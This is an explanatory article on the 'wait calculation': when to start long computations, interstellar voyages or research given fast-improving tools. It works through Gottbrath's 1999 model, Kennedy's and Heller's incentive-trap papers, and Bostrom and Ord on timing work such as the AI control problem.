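# When to start work if future tools will be much faster

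## The basic model from long computations, 1999

The wait calculation is a way to work out whether a long job will finish sooner, or take less effort, if people wait for better tools before starting it. It matters for jobs that take years and depend on something that improves quickly, such as computers. A group of astronomers wrote down the basic version in 1999 for computer simulations. Other writers have since applied the same reasoning to starships, AI training, research projects and, most recently, moral questions that a future AI might answer better than people can today.

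Suppose a research group can afford one computer, and its simulation would take 100 months on the best machine it can buy today. Suppose also that the speed the same money buys doubles every 18 months. If the group buys now, it will have the result in 100 months. If it waits three years, it can buy a machine four times as fast and run the simulation in 25 months. It will then have the result 61 months from now, more than three years sooner than if it had bought immediately.

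Waiting does not help with short jobs. A 12-month simulation would take only 3 months on the later machine, but the result would arrive after 39 months instead of 12. If the speed of the relevant tool doubles every h months (the doubling time), its continuous growth rate is g = ln 2 / h, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. Waiting gives an earlier result only if the job would take longer on today's machine than the break-even length, which is 1/g, or about 1.44 doubling times. With a doubling time of 18 months, g is about 0.0385 per month and the break-even length is about 26 months.

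### Deriving the best delay

The derivation comes from *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), a five-page paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound. It uses "slacking" to mean delay, and a footnote on the first page gives the writing time as two days.

The model assumes a version of Moore's law in which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, had made a narrower prediction about the density of transistors on a chip. In 1965 he expected it to double every year, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019, *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*). The 18-month figure for speed allowed for faster clocks as well as more transistors.

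Let N be the time the job would take on the best machine that the budget buys today, and let s be the delay before the group buys a machine and starts. After that delay the machine on sale is 2^(s/h) times as fast, so the job runs for N·2^(−s/h). Counted from today, the finish time is the delay plus the run:

T(s) = s + N·2^(−s/h)

Each month of delay adds a month to the first term. It also shortens the second term, though by less and less as the delay goes on. Since 2^(−s/h) equals e^(−gs), the finish time changes with the delay at the rate

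dT/ds = 1 − gN·e^(−gs)

The finish time is earliest where this rate is zero, which happens when e^(gs) = gN. Solving for s gives

best delay = (1/g)·ln(gN)

The second derivative, g²N·e^(−gs), is always positive, so this point is a minimum. If gN is less than 1, the logarithm is negative and the best start date is in the past, which in practice means starting now. Gottbrath and colleagues note in a footnote that this case would require "anti-slack", and they don't pursue it.

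At the best delay, e^(−gs) equals 1/(gN), so the run takes N/(gN) = 1/g. A well-timed job therefore runs for the same length of time once it has started, whatever its size. With 18-month doubling, every job above the break-even length should wait until it would take 26 months to run, then begin. The finish time is (1/g)·(1 + ln(gN)), which grows slowly with N, so a job twice as large finishes only one doubling time later.

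The same answer follows without calculus. If the 100-month job waits one month, the machine gets about 3.9% faster and the run shortens by 3.8 months, so the job finishes 2.8 months sooner. Once the run is down to 26 months, waiting another month shortens it by only a month, so the job no longer finishes sooner. A job that would already take less than 26 months finishes later if it waits at all.

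| Length on today's machine | Best delay | Run once started | Finish, from today | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | none | 12 months | 12 months | none |
| 41.2 months | 12 months | 26 months | 38 months | about 3 months |
| 100 months | 35 months | 26 months | 61 months | 39 months |

Gottbrath and colleagues chose a job length of 41.2 months because it makes the best delay exactly one year. Waiting gains little when a job is just above the break-even length, and in this case a year's wait brings the result forward by 3.25 months, or 8%. Reading from their graph, they say a ten-month wait would finish a 40-month job five months early, but their formula gives only 2.8. Waiting saves a lot of time only if the job is several times the break-even length. The exact start date matters little for such a job, since the 100-month simulation loses only about three months if the group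 buys its machine a year too early or too late.

Frenkel, a chemist at Cambridge, reached the same result in *Simulations* (2012) by imagining a race between a group that starts a calculation immediately on the fastest computer available and competitors who wait for a better one. He used a break-even length of 2.17 years, which is again 26 months. The group that waits can win only if the calculation is longer than that. Frenkel therefore advised against buying a computer for a calculation that will take several years. He meant elapsed time, so a calculation that uses a thousand processor-years on a thousand processors takes one year and should start now.

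At least one researcher checked a real project against the rule. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a 2001 thesis on the pulsations of stars, describes a parallel computer that its author built for the work. Processor speeds quadrupled soon after, but the calculations had taken less time than the 26-month limit, so building the computer at once had been the right choice.

### Why the answer is never to wait forever

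The formula shows that further delay eventually stops helping, even if computers keep getting faster. Each extra year of waiting pushes the start back by a full year, while the run time can only shrink towards zero. Gottbrath and colleagues found it "reassuring" that a minimum job size exists, since without one nobody would ever get anything done.

The recommended start date also stays the same as time passes. Suppose the group with the 100-month job redoes the calculation after a year. The job would take 63 months on the machines then on sale, and the best remaining delay would be 23 months, exactly 12 fewer than before. After 35 months, the best remaining delay is zero. A group that follows the rule but keeps postponing must have changed one of the inputs, usually by making the job bigger. If it enlarges its simulation every time computers improve, it will always have 100 months of work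 ahead and will never start. To avoid this, Gottbrath and colleagues suggest choosing problems that take about 26 months on a machine one can buy today.

If a job is longer than the break-even length, the same job started later on a faster computer can finish first, while shorter jobs finish in the order people start them. Writers on interstellar travel later built their models around this overtaking.

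### Finish time and effort

So far, a delay has counted as good only if the result arrives earlier, which is the finish-time test. An example in the 1999 paper fits a different standard, the effort test, which judges a delay by how much work it saves. A group with a 40-month calculation could start now and compute for 40 months, or its members could spend two years at the beach, buy a new machine, and finish at the same time. By the formula, the new machine would need about 16 months (the paper rounds this down to a year). The two plans tie on the finish-time test, but waiting is much better on the effort test because the machine runs for 24 fewer months and the researchers have two years for something else.

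For very long jobs, the tests allow very different delays. The 100-month simulation finishes earliest if the group waits 35 months to start it. But if the group only needs the result by month 100, it can wait almost 98 months and run the whole simulation in the last ten weeks.

For short jobs, the tests can give opposite answers. A 12-month simulation that waits 18 months to start will run for 6 months and finish at month 24. Waiting halves the running time but delivers the result a year late. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a year's delay matters, which the growth of computing speed doesn't determine.

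The effort test is also less stable, because the run keeps getting shorter the longer the start is delayed. The amount of work therefore has no minimum, and someone who cares only about saving effort should wait forever. The test gives a usable answer only when combined with a deadline or a penalty for lateness. If each month of running counts as much as k months of lateness, the combined total is smallest when the job starts at a run length of 1/((1 + k)g). With k = 1 and 18-month doubling, that is 13 months, half of the usual break-even length. An argument for delay based on saved effort therefore has to account for what happens while the result is missing, but one based on an earlier finish does not, because the person who waits gets the result sooner and gives up nothing.

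### What the model assumes

The derivation depends on five assumptions. All are reasonable for an astronomer with a grant and a simulation to run, but each is doubtful in some other situations.

1. The amount of work is fixed, and the worker knows it in advance. If the group waits 35 months for a job that it believes to be 100 months long, and the job turns out to be 41 months long, the result arrives more than four months later than if it had started at once. Often the best way to learn how long a job will take is to begin it.

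2. Tools improve at a steady rate that does not depend on the worker. One observatory's decision to postpone a purchase does nothing to the computer industry. If every customer postponed, chip makers would lose the income that pays for the next generation.

3. The worker buys tools once and never upgrades. Frenkel made the same assumption and called it somewhat unrealistic. Switching to a better machine in the middle of a job makes an early start much less costly.

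4. The result has value only when it is complete. Half a simulation counts for nothing, and the group learns nothing on the way that would help it with the other half.

5. The output is the same whoever or whatever produces it. The same program with the same inputs should give the same numbers on a machine from 1999 and on one from 2002. Gottbrath and colleagues never state this assumption, and for a simulation they hardly need to.

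The model's fixed amount of work, N, was already a simplification for simulations, because a new algorithm can suddenly reduce N and hardware growth rates don't include that gain. Frenkel points out that better algorithms have sometimes sped up calculations more than better hardware has. Someone in the 1960s who knew about Moore's law could have predicted fairly well how large a system researchers would simulate fifty years later, but not the methods they now use to study rare events. Some of these methods made entirely new kinds of calculation possible.

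### After single-processor speed stopped doubling

The steady growth rate was the first assumption to fail. For decades, transistors used less power as they shrank, so the power drawn by each square millimetre of chip stayed about the same. This pattern, called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard, who described it, let manufacturers raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. In the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law*, Ian Fisk, who co-directs scientific computing at the Flatiron Institute, recalls that researchers once had to wait only two years for a machine twice as fast. Clock speeds levelled off in 2005. Laboratories that used to retire their machines after three years now expect to keep them for about five.

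According to Turing Award winners Hennessy and Patterson, processor speed grew by roughly 50% a year from 1986 to about 2002, close to the 18-month doubling in the 1999 paper. They put the doubling time after Dennard scaling ended at 3.5 years, then 6, and finally about 20. Meanwhile, manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Extra cores speed up only work that can run in parallel. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the whole job more than ten times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

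Growth rates therefore now differ by the kind of job. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on software for simulating magnetised gas in strong gravity, gives a doubling time since 2008 of a little over 8 years for a single core. The doubling time is 2.5 years for whole processors with all their cores, and about 2 years for graphics processors, which do thousands of simple operations at once. The single-core figure is shorter than the 20 years that Hennessy and Patterson give for the latest period, partly because it averages over a longer period. The table applies each rate to the 100-month simulation.

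| Tool | Doubling time | Break-even length | Advice for a 100-month job | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, 1986 to about 2002 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | wait 35 months, save 39 | Hennessy and Patterson |
| Processor, after Dennard scaling | 3.5 years | 5 years | wait 30 months, save 9 | Hennessy and Patterson |
| Processor, near the limit of Amdahl's law | 6 years | 8.7 years | start now | Hennessy and Patterson |
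| Processor, latest period | 20 years | 29 years | start now | Hennessy and Patterson |
| Single core since 2008 | 8.3 years | 12 years | start now | *KHARMA* |
| Whole processor, all cores | 2.5 years | 3.6 years | wait 36 months, save 20 | *KHARMA* |
| Graphics processor | 2 years | 2.9 years | wait 37 months, save 28 | *KHARMA* |

Where waiting still saves time, the recommended wait hardly changes from row to row, but the time saved drops from 39 months to 9. The advice becomes less reliable as growth slows. A group that waits 35 months because it expects speed to double every 18 months, when the true doubling time is 20 years, finishes at month 125, later than if it had started on day one with the slow machine.

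A puzzle set in the same year as the paper shows how hard these rates are to forecast, even for an expert. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest designed a calculation for MIT that was meant to take 35 years. It required about 80 trillion squarings, each of which needed the result of the one before, so a thousand computers would be no faster than one. The number of steps that a job must do one after another is called its serial depth, and here it included every step. Rivest's 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, explained the forecast. He had estimated that a 1999 machine could do 3,000 squarings a second, and would therefore need more than 800 years. He then assumed that speed would grow by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that. He anticipated the slowdown, and his rates were far more cautious than a doubling every 18 months,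 which is 59% a year.

The puzzle was solved 15 years early, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019). Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019) reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved it on 15 April 2019 after three years and three months of computing. His program must have averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, some 260 times the 1999 figure, whereas the forecast growth would have given a factor of around 20. Much of the difference came from software, since Rivest had based his estimate on a Java program and Fabrot used faster code. A second team solved the puzzle on 10 May 2019, after two months of computing on chips they had configured for the task. Fabrot finished 25 days earlier, but the second team, which started later, ran its machines for 37 fewer months, not counting the labour of designing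 the hardware.

Gains of this kind have become more important as progress in chips has stalled. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argue that transistors cannot get much smaller and that further speed will have to come from software, algorithms and hardware design. Hennessy and Patterson repeat one of that group's examples, a program that multiplies two matrices, written in Python, which is convenient but slow. Rewriting it in C, a faster language, made it 47 times as fast, and further changes to suit the hardware made it more than 62,000 times as fast as the original. They concede that the gap is usually smaller, but think that many programs could still run 100 to 1,000 times as fast.

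Such gains depend on somebody doing the work rather than on time passing, and often that person could do it now. If the group with the 100-month simulation spent three months making its program ten times faster, it would have its result after 13 months, compared with 61 months if it instead waited for the best time to start.

The price of computing, which the 1999 paper assumed would keep falling, has risen for a time. *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (TechSpot, July 2026) reported computer scientist Daniel Lemire's view that the jump in memory prices was a historical anomaly after decades of steady decline. In August, Nvidia's largest customers learned that servers with its AI chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*). By November, some server makers were raising prices by up to 45%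 months after customers had signed contracts (Ferreira, 2026, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*). At a 45% higher price, a fixed budget buys about two thirds as many of the same servers, so a simulation that would have taken 100 months takes 145.

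## Starships that later ships would overtake, 1944 to 2017

The same reasoning applies to a voyage to another star. The distance corresponds to the amount of work and the ship's speed to the computer's speed, so a ship that leaves later can arrive first if it flies fast enough. According to Centauri Dreams, Paul Gilster's website about interstellar flight, either Voyager probe would take more than 70,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, if it were heading there. A ship that left a thousand years later and flew a hundred times as fast would arrive more than 68,000 years earlier.

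Novelists described this kind of overtaking long before anyone calculated it. In Bernhard Kellermann's *The Tunnel* (1913), crews spend 24 years digging a railway tunnel under the Atlantic. The first train runs two years later and takes 24 hours, compared with a week by ocean liner. By then aircraft fly between New York and Berlin in less than a day, and nobody wants the train. Centauri Dreams treats the novel as an early case of the wait calculation, but the story matches it only loosely. The tunnel fails because a different technology improved, so waiting for better drills would not have saved it.

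A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus", published in the magazine *Astounding* in January 1944, is a much closer precedent. Its travellers take 500 years to reach Alpha Centauri and find it already settled by people who left Earth later in faster ships. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) cites Robert Heinlein's *Time for the Stars* as another precedent.

In a draft article, *Interstellar Travel with 20th Century Technology* (1977), the computer scientist John McCarthy thought it pointless to begin a thousand-year expedition if waiting twenty years would cut the journey to 900 years. If technology kept improving at its current rate, he expected this to remain true for one or two hundred years, so a ship leaving in 2100 would arrive before one leaving in 2000. McCarthy gave no rule for when to stop waiting, but his figures imply that speed grows by about 0.5% a year. At that rate,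 waiting leads to an earlier arrival only if the trip would take more than about 190 years.

### Kennedy's incentive trap

Andrew Kennedy gave the problem its usual name, the incentive trap, in *Interstellar Travel* (2006), a paper in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. Travellers who expect progress to continue also expect a later ship to pass them and settle the destination first, so they stay at home. If every later generation reasons the same way, nobody ever leaves.

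Kennedy replied that the trap has an end. His example was a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light years away, at 150 kilometres per second. That is about ten times the speed at which NASA's New Horizons probe was due to cross Pluto's orbit, but the trip would still take 12,000 years. Kennedy then supposed that the achievable speed doubles every 100 years. After 690 years of waiting, a ship could make the trip in 100 years and arrive 790 years from now. A slower ship that left after 635 years would take 145 years and arrive slightly sooner, 780 years from now. The best departure date is the one that minimises total waiting and travel time, the same kind of calculation as in the 1999 model for computers. Kennedy concluded that it "would be irrational" to ignore this minimum.

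There is a best date to leave even if growth isn't steadily exponential. A ship that leaves today reaches Barnard's Star in 12,000 years, and no ship that leaves after it arrives can beat it. So the ship that arrives first must leave within the next 12,000 years. Once a ship can leave in year 635 and arrive in year 780, the limit falls to 780 years. Faster growth changes the best date but can't postpone it beyond the limit. Kennedy made a similar point in the discussion on Centauri Dreams, where he said the calculation also works for growth that speeds up over time.

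A small error in the departure date delays arrival only slightly compared with the length of the whole undertaking. On Kennedy's figures, a ship arrives about 44 years later than the best one if it leaves a century too early, and about 28 years later if it leaves a century too late. Even so, he thought the date would matter a great deal to rival groups that wanted to settle the same planet, since they would need a return on an enormous investment.

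He also suggested that travellers who leave at the best time should find the planet empty, while those who leave at any other time should find people there. If the latter find nobody, they will know that growth has slowed or stopped. This inference is weak, because the planet could also be empty if nobody else decided to go.

### Whether growth would last that long

Kennedy's schedule requires spacecraft speeds to grow about 83-fold over more than six centuries. He defended this with economic history, which Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) describes. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's population, which did not recover until 1600. Yet about 150 years after the plague, Europeans had reached America, built better ships and developed new kinds of banking. Gilster, who trained as a medievalist, found Kennedy's optimism hard to accept.

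The examples show that trade and wealth can recover from a catastrophe, but they are less convincing evidence about spacecraft, whose top speed can stay the same for decades while the economy grows.

Kennedy also advised against waiting for breakthroughs. He regarded overall growth as the sum of many sectors, in which a single discovery rarely changes the total rate, and concluded that travellers should use the known rate to decide when to leave. That is reasonable for a forecast of world output, but the speed of a starship depends on far fewer inventions, and a new engine could change it abruptly.

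Readers of Centauri Dreams raised a more basic objection. Someone who waits to buy a computer can rely on other customers to pay for progress, but starships have no other customers. If all of humanity waits, nobody builds and tests the slow ships from which engineers would learn to build fast ones. One reader gave the example of a ship driven by nuclear explosions, which no ordinary industry would develop for its own purposes. Some progress, such as stronger materials or cheaper lasers, could still come from elsewhere, but then the calculation should include only that part of the growth rate.

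### Three published answers for Barnard's Star

Published accounts of Kennedy's work give very different arrival dates for the same star. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the 2006 paper, which gives a wait of 635 years, a trip of 145 years and growth of "about 1.4% per annum". In *The Wait Calculation* (2013), Kennedy gave a wait of 967 years and a trip of 144. The astrophysicist René Heller gave a total of 712 years, which he attributed to the 2006 paper.

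The growth rate needs attention first. If speed itself grew by 1.4% a year, it would double every 50 years, and the best trip would last 1/ln(1.014), or 72 years. This is half the length that Kennedy gives. His figures fit if 1.4% is the growth of the power available for propulsion. A ship's energy of motion is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so speed grows only as the square root of energy:

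√1.014 ≈ 1.007

Speed then grows by 0.7% a year and doubles in just under 100 years, which matches the doubling time in Kennedy's text. The break-even trip takes 1/(½·ln 1.014), or 144 years. As in the computing model, the best-timed trip always takes this long, regardless of the destination or how slow today's ships are.

The wait does depend on today's speed. With a present trip of 12,000 years, it is

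144 × ln(12,000/144) ≈ 636 years

which matches Kennedy's 635 apart from rounding. The calculation in 2013 began from a speed ten times lower, about 15 kilometres per second. The present trip then takes 120,000 years, and the extra wait is the time in which speed grows tenfold, 144 × ln 10, or 331 years. Adding this to 636 gives 967. The two papers therefore agree about growth, and they differ only over how fast a ship could fly at the start.

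| Calculation | Growth in speed | Starting speed | Wait | Trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 2006 | 0.7% a year | 150 km/s | 635 years | 145 years | 780 years |
| Kennedy, 2013 | 0.7% a year | 15 km/s | 967 years | 144 years | 1,111 years |
| 1.4% taken as growth in speed | 1.4% a year | 150 km/s | 368 years | 72 years | 440 years |
| The same, from a slower start | 1.4% a year | 15 km/s | 534 years | 72 years | 606 years |

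Heller's total of 712 years matches none of these rows. He described Kennedy's 1.4% as growth in speed, starting from the speed of New Horizons, but those inputs give about 606 years. He also wrote that Kennedy assumed a doubling time of 100 years, which is incompatible with 1.4% growth in speed. Heller seems to have misread Kennedy, and the better figure for the 2006 paper is 780 years, which follows from Kennedy's own words.

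An independent calculation for another star supports this reading. Appell (2020), in *Q: When should we launch a spaceship to another star system?*, found that the best plan for reaching Proxima Centauri, the nearest single star, was to wait 852 years and then travel for 144. The trip took as long as in the earlier calculation, even though the distance and starting speed were different. Appell also checked whether time spent speeding up and slowing down would change the result, and found that each would take only about ten days at an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity.

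How much speed a ship gains from extra power depends on its engine. McCarthy's draft covers a nuclear-electric rocket that accelerates for much of the journey. The rocket's travel time falls only as the cube root of its power per kilogram, so making the trip ten times shorter would take a thousandfold increase in that ratio. If power per kilogram grew 1.4% a year, the break-even trip for such a rocket would be about 216 years instead of 144. The wait calculation therefore has to use the rate at which the job gets faster, which may be much lower than the rate at which the underlying technology improves.

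### Millis on incessant obsolescence

Marc Millis, a former NASA propulsion scientist, called the problem incessant obsolescence. His postulate holds that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will reach the destination sooner and with more modern equipment. Taken literally, this contradicts Kennedy's result, but Millis (2011), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, called it only a postulate, cited Kennedy and agreed that it "will eventually expire". Popular Science's *We Won’t Have Enough Power For Interstellar Travel Until At Least 2211*, by contrast, stated that the ships would be obsolete by the time anyone could build them.

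The main difference is that Kennedy asked which departure would arrive first, while Millis asked when humanity would have enough energy to send anything at all. Millis discussed obsolescence as one of several reasons people might put off a mission they could already fly.

His estimate starts from world energy production, which grew by an average of 1.89% a year between 1980 and 2007. To find how much of that energy might go into a starship, he calculated the share of US energy consumption used to launch the Space Shuttle, which peaked at about 1.3 millionths in 1985. He assumed that the world would one day devote the same share of its energy to an interstellar mission, and looked for the year in which this would be enough.

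One of his missions is a ten-tonne probe that reaches Alpha Centauri, stops there and reports back within 75 years. Even if all the energy went into moving the probe, there would not be enough until about 2463. A ship carrying 500 colonists could leave sooner, around 2196, because it has no particular destination and only needs to escape the Sun's gravity. It is 2,500 times as heavy as the probe but needs less energy, because it flies at less than 1/400 of the speed and energy rises with the square of speed.

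These dates are very uncertain. The yearly growth figures varied so much that Millis also ran the calculation with rates of 3.62% and 0.16%, which move the probe's launch to 2247 and 7343 respectively.

Millis did not combine his energy forecast with Kennedy's calculation, though he named this as future work. As a rough estimate, his average energy growth rate of 1.89% a year means speed grows about 0.94% a year, so the break-even trip is about 107 years. His probe would spend 71 years in flight, and the other 4 of the 75 years are for the signal's return. Because the flight is shorter than the break-even trip, later probes of the same kind would not overtake one that left in 2463. If the aim were simply to arrive first, a slower probe could leave around 2419 and arrive about eight years before it. At this growth rate, the risk of being overtaken would already have stopped being a reason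 to wait by the time Millis's probe became possible.

He also argues that being overtaken matters only in a race. The abstract of the journal version, *First Interstellar Missions, Considering Energy and Incessant Obsolescence* (2010), adds that even in a race it matters only for a limited time. People who want to leave Earth as early as possible, or to give humanity a refuge elsewhere, lose nothing if a faster ship passes them. People who want to improve the technology should launch soon and often.

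The Fermi Explorer Mission, a nonprofit group of entrepreneurs, announced in September 2026 that it hoped to send a small probe towards Alpha Centauri by 2029, for less than $15 million. The trip would take about 80,000 years, according to *Nonprofit wants to launch 80,000-year mission to Alpha Centauri in 2029* (Wall, 2026). At Kennedy's growth rate, a ship that left 909 years later would arrive about 79,000 years before the probe. The founders know this and hope to be "the first to leave and the last to arrive". They want to make interstellar travel seem real and to encourage later generations, and waiting until 2938 to launch would do neither for people alive today.

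### Heller's speed records

Kennedy's results depend on a growth rate from general economic trends. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, instead used speed records, from Richard Trevithick's steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre per second, to Voyager 1, which was leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres per second in 2015. Speed grew about 17,000-fold in those 211 years, which is 4.72% a year, or a doubling every 15 years. This growth rate shortens the break-even trip from 144 years to about 22.

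If speeds grew from Voyager's at Heller's rate, a mission to Barnard's Star would leave after about 184 years and travel for 22 years. Kennedy's 2013 calculation starts from nearly the same speed but gives a total more than five times as long.

Heller drew the line through only the first and last records, and he did not claim it would continue. He cautioned that small changes in the growth rate have dramatic effects on the predictions. Doubling or halving either speed would change the doubling time by only about a year, so that estimate is not sensitive to the exact records he chose. That check doesn't show whether the trend still holds. Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977, and no later probe has left the solar system faster. If the record speed had doubled every 15 years after that launch, it would have been nearly six times higher in 2015. Heller also lists NASA's solar probe, which was due to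 reach 195 kilometres per second, but by falling towards the Sun.

### What a speed limit changes

At Heller's growth rate, the simple formula gives a best trip time of 22 years whatever the distance, so a ship bound for a star 30 light years away would have to fly at 1.4 times the speed of light. Heller corrected this by assuming that the ship's energy, rather than its speed, grows steadily. At low speeds, the two assumptions give the same result. As the ship approaches light speed, each further doubling of energy adds less to its speed, and a trip of 30 light years can never take less than 30 years.

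The correction hardly matters for Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away. If a probe could already make the trip in 100 years, the best wait would be 33.1 years without the correction and 32.8 years with it. By then the probe would reach 19.6% of light speed, and Heller found the same speed whatever starting point he used. Once a probe can fly that fast, waiting longer delays the arrival.

Breakthrough Starshot, a privately funded project to send tiny probes to Alpha Centauri, aimed at 20% of light speed. Heller noted that this was close to his threshold, but the threshold depends heavily on how fast speeds grow. It is roughly the distance divided by the break-even travel time, and 4.3 light years in 21.7 years is 19.8% of light speed. If the annual growth rate were one percentage point lower than Heller's estimate, the threshold would be about 16%, and if it were one point higher, about 24%.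 At Kennedy's growth rate the threshold is only 3%, which implies that the mission should leave much sooner, once such speeds became possible.

The limit has a larger effect for more distant stars. Heller calculated the best launch dates for the ten nearest bright star systems, counting from when a probe that can travel at 20% of the speed of light becomes available. The table shows four of these systems, with trip times worked out from his distances and speeds.

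| Destination | Distance | Further wait | Speed at launch | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.3 light years | none | 20% of light speed | 22 years |
| Sirius | 8.6 light years | 13 years | 36% | 24 years |
| Tau Ceti | 11.9 light years | 20 years | 46% | 26 years |
| 70 Ophiuchi | 16.6 light years | 25 years | 57% | 29 years |

Without a speed limit, every trip in the last column would take 22 years. With one, waiting stops helping earlier, so ships should leave sooner and spend longer on the way. The effect is larger in Heller's model for a star 100 light years away. Under the simple formula, the ship would wait 68 years and then travel at more than four times light speed. When the formula is corrected for the speed limit, the ship should wait about 48 years and then travel at 93% of light speed. The flight would take about 108 years, and even an infinitely powerful engine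 could shorten it by only eight.

Heller combined these results into an optimistic forecast that probes could reach all ten systems by 2117, if a probe capable of 20% of light speed became available by 2062 and available energy kept growing at the historical rate. The historical trend would not reach 20% of light speed until 2191, about 150 years after Starshot's planned launch around 2040. Starshot would therefore be a sudden jump ahead of the trend, and Heller assumed that steady growth would resume from the new level. Kennedy had told travellers not to count on such jumps, and past growth in speed is weak evidence of how fast laser-driven sails would improve after one.

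### Breakthrough Starshot after 2017

The jump has not happened. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the investor Yuri Milner launched Starshot in 2016. They planned to attach a probe weighing a few grams to a thin sail and push the sail with powerful lasers on Earth. In 2025 the project's executive director, Pete Worden, told Scientific American that it was on hold and was trying to pass parts of its work to others (*How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*).

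James Benford, who led the sail team, disputes that Starshot failed. In *Starshot is a Success Part I* (2026), he writes that the project paused in 2024 to restructure and find wider support. In his view, its first phase achieved its aim of looking for obstacles that would make the idea impossible and finding credible answers to them. He estimates that this phase cost $25 million and rejects the magazine's figure of $4.5 million. But he says the answers exist only as concepts and still need experiments. Work on sail materials continues. Greenwood (2026) reported on 6 December, in *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years*, that nobody had yet built a spacecraft capable of the mission.

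Neither Kennedy's model nor Heller's includes the knowledge lost during a pause like this one. The people who worked on the first phase have moved to other projects, and their final report is still unpublished. Benford expects that a second team would have to relearn part of what the first team knew.

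## Applying the idea to human research, from 2014

Starshot lost knowledge when it paused because that knowledge was in people's heads, and the same thing happens whenever research is postponed. A computer costs nothing until someone buys it, but researchers are already alive, and a year they don't spend on one problem goes to another or is lost. They also learn as they work, train other people, and sometimes find out that they chose the wrong question. Choosing a start date therefore means choosing what people should work on now and what they should leave for later. The Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord wrote about this choice in 2014.

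### Bostrom on what a discovery is worth

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In "Philosophy with a deadline", the first section of the last chapter, "Crunch time", Bostrom describes a discovery as an act that moves information from a later date to an earlier one. The discovery's value is the value of having the information sooner, which may be much less than the value of the information itself. If a mathematician proves a theorem that somebody else would have proved three years later, the world gains three years' use of the theorem.

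Those three years can matter a great deal if people use the result at once. They can also matter if other theorists build on it, but Bostrom says this further work must also be important and urgent, since otherwise it could have waited too. He then compares the gain with what the same person could have achieved on a different problem. He repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, proves that the winner could have done something important and didn't.

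The same reasoning applies to philosophy. Bostrom expects superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced human intelligence, to be better at fundamental questions than today's thinkers. He therefore suggests postponing some of the "eternal questions" and working first to raise the chance that more competent successors will exist. That means focusing on problems that must be solved before an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise of AI to superintelligence. The main one is the control problem, which is how to keep such an AI from acting against human interests.

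*Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarizes this advice as working on time-sensitive problems before timeless ones. Bostrom qualifies it in his endnotes. He wants only some of the best minds to move away from pure mathematics and philosophy, and he grants that research can be worth doing because it educates or entertains people.

In Bostrom's argument, as in the 1999 model, a better tool will later do the job faster. The astronomers could take two years off and computers would improve anyway, but Bostrom's philosophers would spend the wait trying to make sure that the better tool arrives safely. He gives no growth rate or break-even length, so people can use his argument to decide which problems to take first, but not when to start the rest.

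Some online readers disliked the joke about the Fields Medal. They argued that new mathematics helps nearly every other science and lets people think about things, such as chaos, for which they previously had no concepts. Bostrom's exception for urgent further work covers some of this, but nobody can reliably predict which theorem will turn out to be urgent. Another reader thought Bostrom was wrong to treat the two kinds of work as interchangeable. Someone brilliant at number theory may be no better than average at AI safety, in which case much less is lost if they stay in number theory.

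A member of the reading group wanted the opposite order. This reader wrote that the hardest questions in the book are about what "value" means, so science should slow down until philosophy catches up. That remedy is extreme, but people may have to answer one of the oldest questions in philosophy, what is valuable, before they can give a powerful AI its goals. Bostrom accepts that some philosophy bears on such risks, though writers in 2025 and 2026 went further and proposed leaving much of ethics to AI.

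### Ord's reasons to work earlier or later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He gave one reason to work later and four to work earlier.

The reason to work later is nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant problems poorly and so are more likely to work on the wrong thing. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that she had studied the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She could have achieved more by starting later with better information.

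Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, took a similar idea much further in a conversation that *Superintelligence 29* reprints. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. A commenter on the page accepted that some technical work may be premature, but noted that an overcrowded Mars would be easy to recognise, while the moment when safety research becomes possible might be much harder to see and might come too late. The commenter suggested that researchers who want to wait should name in advance a signal, such as a particular test result, that would make them start.

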